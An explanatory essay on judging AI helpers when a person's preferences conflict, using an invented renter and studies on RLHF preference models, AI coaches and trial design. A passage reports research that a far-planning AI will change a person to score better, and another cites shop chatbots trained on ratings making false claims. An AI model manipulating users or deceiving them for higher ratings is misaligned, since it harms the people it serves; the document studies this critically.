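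Her preference cycle can also reappear when she picks between criteria. In the invented case, her ratings favour A, her choices favour B, and her enjoyment favours C. If she knows this and picks a criterion based on which flat it favours, she will usually prefer ratings to choices, choices to enjoyment, and enjoyment to ratings.

She could pick the criterion before learning which flat it favours, so that her preferences between the flats don't influence her choice. But somebody still has to decide how she picks. The helper could interview her about what matters in life, let her live by each criterion for a while and see how she feels, or let her choose from a list. These are the three fallback strategies again, and they could lead to three different criteria. If she chooses among these methods herself, somebody has to decide how she makes that choice too.

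Letting Dana choose the criterion in advance doesn't make it correct, but it still makes an agency easier to hold to account, because the agency can't choose the criterion after seeing the results. Suppose an agency picks a flat at random from several equally good ones, takes three independent measurements of it with the same normal errors as before, and reports only the best. The reported score will again be 0.85 too high on average. If Dana has already named the measure, the agency can report only that score, and the average excess disappears.

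### Fitting the person to the measure

A helper can also make the person and the measure agree by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which an AI can permanently change a person from one self to another, and the person's current self determines the AI's score at each step. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if it can achieve a higher long-run average score with the changed self than with the original, even if nobody built it to manipulate people.

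People can also deliberately change how others express their preferences. An AI system that learns from human choices needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people turn what they want into choices. Researchers usually look for a model that fits how people already choose, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be influenced to choose in the way a given model assumes.

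Participants first learned to play a simple game in which they steered a delivery vehicle around a grid. They also learned how the game awards points, for example by taking one away for every move and giving 50 for reaching the destination. They then watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. One preference model, called partial return, assumes that people tend to prefer the route that collects more points:

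P(route 1 over route 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(points on route 1 − points on route 2))

Under the other model, which uses regret in the machine-learning sense, people prefer the route with fewer bad decisions. Routes can rank differently under the two models. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may collect more points over a short stretch than one that heads straight there, but it has made worse decisions.

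Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to move people's choices towards one model or the other, and compared those choices with a control group's. They also checked whether an AI system that assumed the same model learned the points system better from the altered choices.

| What the researchers did | Target model | People in the altered group | Did choices fit the model better? | Did the AI learn better? |
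|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Showed each route's score under the model | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed each route's score under the model | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use the model | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it did worse |
| Trained people to use the model | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
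| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | Regret | 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the scores changed their choices, even though the researchers didn't tell them to use the scores. For the change of question, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

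In a further test, which used a game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, neither new question significantly moved people towards its target model, and one significantly moved them towards a model the researchers hadn't been aiming for. Most of the groups were very small and the games were simple, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other decisions. But the experiments show that the way somebody collects choices can affect how well a model seems to fit the person.

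Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to help people express a points system in a form the AI could interpret correctly, without changing what people wanted. Everyone learned the same points system, and because the researchers knew it, they could check whether the help had worked. It failed in one case, where training people in partial return made their choices fit the partial return model better, but the AI learned the points system less well from those choices. The researchers attributed this to limits on what the model can identify from people's choices. Without the points system to check against, they would have seen only the better fit.

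Suppose an agency's software assumes that Dana gives each flat a total score and chooses between flats by the same kind of formula. She takes A over B 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and B over C 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. Under the formula the odds multiply, so she should take A over C with odds of 28 to 3, or about 90% of the time. She actually does so 40% of the time, so the software fits her badly.

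The agency then gives her a score sheet and has her practise adding up points for rent, commute and space. Afterwards she chooses A over C 90% of the time. Her preferences no longer form a cycle, and the software predicts her choices well and recommends A. When the agency offers her the flats again, she confirms the recommendation.

The better fit could mean that the practice helped Dana work out what she wants, or only that it taught her a way of answering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could separate what people wanted from how they expressed it, because they had taught everyone the points system beforehand. But Dana may have had no settled ranking before she practised, in which case the agency has partly created the preferences it now claims to have found. A different score sheet might have led her just as firmly to C. The agency could at least ask her again some weeks later, in plain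 words and without the sheet. If she goes back to taking C over A, the 90% came from the sheet.

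## Testing help against several criteria at once

A judge can guard against circular verdicts by measuring several criteria on the same people, because a helper who aimed at one criterion may still do badly on the others. In four studies that did this, the criteria often gave conflicting results.

### A coin toss that people endorsed

For *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, on questions from whether to dye one's hair to whether to leave one's partner. One side of the coin meant making a change, and the other meant leaving things as they were. Two months later, people whose toss favoured a change were 25 percentage points more likely to have made one. The gap was 11 points for important decisions, such as quitting a job, and 36 points for less important ones, such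 as going on a diet.

People who make changes differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Levitt compared the two sides of the coin instead:

effect of changing = difference in average outcome between the two sides ÷ difference in the share who changed

For important decisions, the share of people who had made a change after six months differed by 0.112 between the two sides of the coin. Average happiness differed by about 0.24 points on a ten-point scale, so the estimated effect of making a change is 0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points. This estimate applies only to people whom the coin could sway, and it assumes that the toss affected their happiness only through what they did.

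| Effect of making a change | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thinks the decision was correct, after two months (0 to 1) | +0.46 | +0.29 |
| Would decide the same way again, after two months (0 to 1) | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Happiness after two months (ten-point scale) | +0.55 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Happiness after six months (ten-point scale) | +2.15 | −0.08 (not significant) |

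A judge who went by endorsement would conclude that the coin helped people by pushing them into diets and gym memberships. Neither change had a clear lasting effect on happiness, although going on a diet did make people happier after two months. For important decisions, the two criteria eventually agreed, but only endorsement showed a clear effect after two months.

Each person's answers were also only weakly correlated with one another. After two months, happiness correlated at 0.18 with thinking the decision was correct and at 0.10 with being willing to repeat it. Even the answers to the two questions about the decision correlated at only 0.28. Some of this weakness is to be expected, since happiness depends on much more than one decision.

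None of these results is circular, because the outcome of the coin toss didn't depend on any information about the person. But Levitt asked about endorsement only at two months, so nobody knows whether it lasted. He didn't measure how people felt from moment to moment or what they would have chosen with better information. He also recruited mostly through media connected with his book *Freakonomics*, and people who are willing to toss a coin about whether to divorce may be unusual.

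### Ratings, progress and ownership

In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to one of three ways of setting career goals for the next month. One group typed three goals without support, another first answered written questions about their work and priorities, and the third talked to an AI coach for about 22 minutes. The analysis covered the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later.

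Immediately afterwards, people rated how likely they were to recommend the system. Ratings from the AI coach group were 0.86 standard deviations higher than those from the group with no support and 0.52 higher than those from the group given written questions. Two weeks later, the difference from the no-support group had shrunk to 0.32, and the difference from the written-questions group was no longer significant. The same 323 people gave both sets of ratings, so dropout can't explain the change. The average rating across all three groups rose slightly, so the gap must have narrowed at least partly because the other groups came to think better of their own goal-setting.

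People who had used the coach also reported more progress than those without support, by 0.33 standard deviations. They reported only 0.08 more than people who had answered the written questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first ratings alone would have made the coach look much better than the questionnaire, though the two may have worked about equally well.

The progress scores are also hard to compare because the groups were reporting progress towards different kinds of goals. In the AI group, 40% of goals were unrelated to careers, compared with 13% without support and 11% with the questionnaire, because the coach went along with people who said something else mattered more. Schimpf and colleagues also measured whether people pursued their goals for their own reasons, and found no difference between the groups. They didn't measure regret, or whether people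 later thought they had picked the right goals.

A coach who helps people work out what they want may also get lower ratings for it. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five AI coaches about subjects such as sleep and fitness, for a total of 155 conversations. They rated their satisfaction and answered questions about each coach on a scale from 1 to 5. With their other answers held constant, satisfaction was 0.15 points lower for each extra point they gave a coach for helping them explore the motivation behind a goal (p = 0.003), and 0.15 points higher for each extra point they gave it for helping them understand their goals.

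Srinivas and colleagues point out that the least popular coach, one of those built to ask about motivation, asked question after question before giving any advice. Users may have been objecting to that rather than to being asked why they want something. Still, a company that trained a coach on user satisfaction could end up with one that avoids asking about motivation, even though someone with Dana's conflicting wishes might need those questions. The study didn't follow up with users, so we can't tell from it whether the unpopular questions helped them.

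Three human experts and an AI model also rated the transcripts. The experts' agreement with the users ranged from 0.25 to 0.52, depending on the subject, and the AI model's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. An outsider's rating is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own, though low agreement doesn't show whose rating was right.

In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write about what they were grateful for, either in a private reflection or in a letter to someone. About half, chosen at random, had an AI system that suggested words to continue the text whenever they paused. For the others, the system asked questions and left the writing to them.

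| Measure | Which kind of AI support did better |
|---|---|
| User experience and usability | Suggested words |
| Increase in positive feelings | Suggested words |
| Increase in life satisfaction | No significant difference |
| Share of ownership credited to oneself rather than the AI | Questions |
| Separate questionnaire on ownership | No significant difference |

The kind of support accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each of user experience, usability and ownership. Among people who received suggested words, those who accepted more of them liked the system more (a correlation of 0.22) but felt less ownership of the text (−0.43). Accepting more suggestions was not significantly related to changes in wellbeing.

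Every participant in Bui and colleagues' study had some AI support, so the study can't show whether either kind of support is better than writing alone. It also can't show whether people would later prefer to have found their own words, because the researchers measured everything straight after the writing. None of the four studies measured informed-choice agreement.

### Setting up a trial

Suppose Dana's housing agency wants to test an AI assistant that helps renters choose a flat. It recruits 1,000 renters and randomly gives 500 the assistant and the other 500 a plain list of available flats. The list is a better comparison than no service, because both groups can rate what they received. The agency should count everyone in the group it assigned them to, including renters who never open the assistant. Otherwise the assistant's group would contain only people who were keen enough to use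 it. This design can show whether the assistant tends to help renters, but not whether it helped Dana.

Before the trial starts, the agency writes down its criteria, its follow-up dates and which result will count most. Five criteria on four dates would make 20 comparisons. If the assistant had no effect, and each comparison had an independent 2.5% chance of significantly favouring it by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. An agency that chose its criterion afterwards could report that comparison.

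It also records what renters want before anyone helps them. Each renter chooses between pairs of sample flats, answers the same pairs again later in the session, and explains what matters to them. A judge needs this record to tell whether an assistant served a renter's wish for space or created it. A similar record in the goal-setting trial would have helped show whether the AI coach had uncovered interests outside work or encouraged them. The questions might themselves help people think, but both groups answer them, so the comparison stays fair.

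Measuring again later shows whether an early advantage lasts. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), 254 adults either had one conversation with a chatbot about a breakup or only filled in surveys. After seven days, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey-only group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The comparison group made it possible to see that the advantage shrank because the survey-only group had mostly caught up, not because the chatbot group had relapsed.

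### Keeping one criterion out of training

If the agency trains its assistant on satisfaction ratings, it should also test the assistant on a held-out criterion, one that training never uses, either directly or to choose between versions of the assistant. In the simulated shops where chatbots learned from customers' ratings, the researchers' measure of true utility was the held-out criterion, and it revealed false claims that the ratings had rewarded.

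The held-out criterion has to measure something different from the training signal. Star ratings would add little if the assistant had learned from thumbs-up clicks, because flattery can raise both. Informed-choice agreement would be better. To measure this, an adviser who doesn't work for the agency could explain all the flats that were available to each renter soon after they sign a lease, and ask which one they would take.

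The agency can fix the criteria in advance without revealing them to the helper by having an outside evaluator write the plan, keep it sealed and publish it with the results. If the helper is a human agent, fairness may require telling them the full list of possible criteria, but the evaluator can withhold which one the trial will use.

A criterion also stops being held out once people act on its results. If developers test ten versions of the assistant and release the one with the best informed-choice score, they have selected for that score even though no version was trained on it. They then need new renters to test the chosen version, and perhaps a different held-out criterion for the next round.

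### Counting the people who drop out

Suppose 350 of the 500 renters with the assistant answer the survey after a year, and 245 of them endorse the help. In the group with the list, 400 answer and 220 endorse it. Among those who answered, 70% of renters with the assistant and 55% of those with the list endorse the help, a lead of 15 points for the assistant.

But 250 people are missing. If everyone missing from the assistant's group would have rejected the help and everyone missing from the list group would have endorsed it, the assistant's figure would be 49% and the list's 64%, which would put the assistant 15 points behind. In the opposite case, the figures would be 79% and 44%, which would put it 35 points ahead. Both extremes are unlikely, but the agency should report them. It could narrow the range by trying much harder to reach a random sample of the missing renters.

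People who stay in a study can differ in important ways from those who leave. Levitt (2016) checked for this in the working paper behind the coin-toss study, also called *Heads or Tails*, using reports from participants' friends. For important decisions, about 86% of participants whose friends reported an action that matched the coin had answered the two-month survey themselves, compared with about 80% of those whose friends reported an action that went against it. The survey therefore somewhat exaggerated how often people followed the coin.

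Similar dropout rates in both groups are reassuring but don't rule out bias. In the breakup trial, 35% of the chatbot group and 31% of the other group missed the seven-day survey. Menzel and colleagues used a statistical model that kept everyone's first answers, including those of people who dropped out. That helps if the recorded answers explain who dropped out, but it can't correct for people who did so because the conversation had upset them if nothing on record shows they were upset.

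People can also drop out before the help is finished. In the goal-setting trial, 53 of the 89 people who dropped out during the first session were in the questionnaire group, where the software made everyone spend at least 20 minutes. Those who stayed in that group may have been unusually motivated, which could have hidden an advantage of the AI coach.

### Three rules for conflicting results

Suppose all 1,000 renters in the agency's trial answer every question. The assistant learned from satisfaction ratings, and informed-choice agreement was the held-out criterion. The adviser measured this agreement just after renters signed their leases, and the other results come from a year later. All the figures are invented.

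| Criterion | Plain list | Assistant | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Informed-choice agreement | 60% | 51% | −9 points (−15 to −3) |
| Average enjoyment (−5 to +5) | 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.3 (+0.05 to +0.55) |
| Satisfied with the service | 62% | 81% | +19 points (+14 to +24) |
| Endorse the help | 64% | 71% | +7 points (+1 to +13) |
| Would rather have another flat (comparative regret) | 43% | 44% | +1 point (−5 to +7) |

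Under a rule that **requires agreement**, the assistant succeeds only if it does better than the plain list on at least one criterion and worse on none. It fails because it does worse on informed-choice agreement. The plain list also fails, because it does worse on three criteria, so the rule doesn't settle which service is better. Like requiring an improvement as judged by every self, this rule tends to favour leaving things alone.

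The rule is hard to game, because a helper can't make up for harm on one criterion by doing well on another. But a stricter version, which requires a significant improvement on every criterion, would reject a lot of good help. Suppose an assistant improves all five criteria, and the trial has an independent 80% chance of detecting each improvement. The trial would detect all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

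**An evaluator can give some criteria a veto.** The agency might decide beforehand that the assistant fails if informed-choice agreement falls by more than five points, and otherwise succeeds if any other criterion improves. The estimated fall is nine points, so the assistant fails. If the agency had given the veto to endorsement instead, the assistant would have passed.

The agency also has to decide how sure it must be that the fall exceeds the five-point limit before it applies the veto. The interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a fall of three, so the true fall could be within the limit. If the veto applies only when the whole interval is beyond the limit, the assistant passes. That rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims harm, while a veto based on the estimate alone is more cautious.

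A veto is easiest to defend when it covers something a judge can check without ranking the flats, such as whether the assistant made false claims about them. Most people would accept that no increase in satisfaction makes up for lying about the heating. It is harder to explain why a six-point fall in informed-choice agreement should outweigh any gain in enjoyment.

The agency could **report a profile** by publishing all five rows without combining them. Readers would see that renters liked the assistant, felt slightly better and were more likely to endorse it, but that fewer of them ended up with the flat they would have chosen if informed. The assistant gained most on the criterion it was trained on and did clearly worse on the one kept out of its training, which is a reason to check whether it steers people by omitting information.

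A profile keeps the information that the other two rules discard, and it suggests what to fix. It doesn't settle whether the agency should keep the assistant in the meantime. It also leaves room for selective reporting, since a press release can put satisfaction in the headline and informed choice near the end. The agency should therefore set the order and format of the table before it sees the results.

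### Why a single score brings back a utility function

The agency could get a definite answer by combining the results into one score. As percentages of each scale, the assistant's gains and losses are −9 for informed choice, +3 for enjoyment, +19 for satisfaction, +7 for endorsement and −1 for regret. With equal weights, the average is +3.8, and the assistant succeeds. If informed choice gets 60% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the score is −2.6, and it fails. The assistant fails whenever informed choice gets more than about 44% of the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally.

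The weights set how much extra enjoyment makes up for a given loss of informed choice, and the data don't show which weights are right. If Dana had coherent preferences over such trade-offs, the agency could try to learn the weights from her. Since she doesn't, whoever sets them has to use their own judgment.

Applied to Dana's flats, the score would give each one a number:

score of a flat = w₁ × its result on criterion 1 + w₂ × its result on criterion 2 + …

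With the weights and measurements fixed, the scores rank every flat without cycles. They therefore form a utility function, but it's the evaluator's rather than Dana's. If B scores higher than A, the evaluator will count moving her from A to B as an improvement, even though she chooses A over B 80% of the time.

Preferring whichever option does better on most criteria avoids having to weight them, but it can bring back the cycle. In the earlier example with three agents, B beats A on enjoyment and choices, C beats B on ratings and enjoyment, and A beats C on ratings and choices.

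An agency with money for only one service still has to choose, and publishing its weights at least lets people see what it valued and object. The agency should also report how far the weights could change before the verdict changed. Here, a reader who gives informed choice half of the total weight and divides the rest equally among the other criteria would reject the assistant, but would keep it if informed choice got a third.
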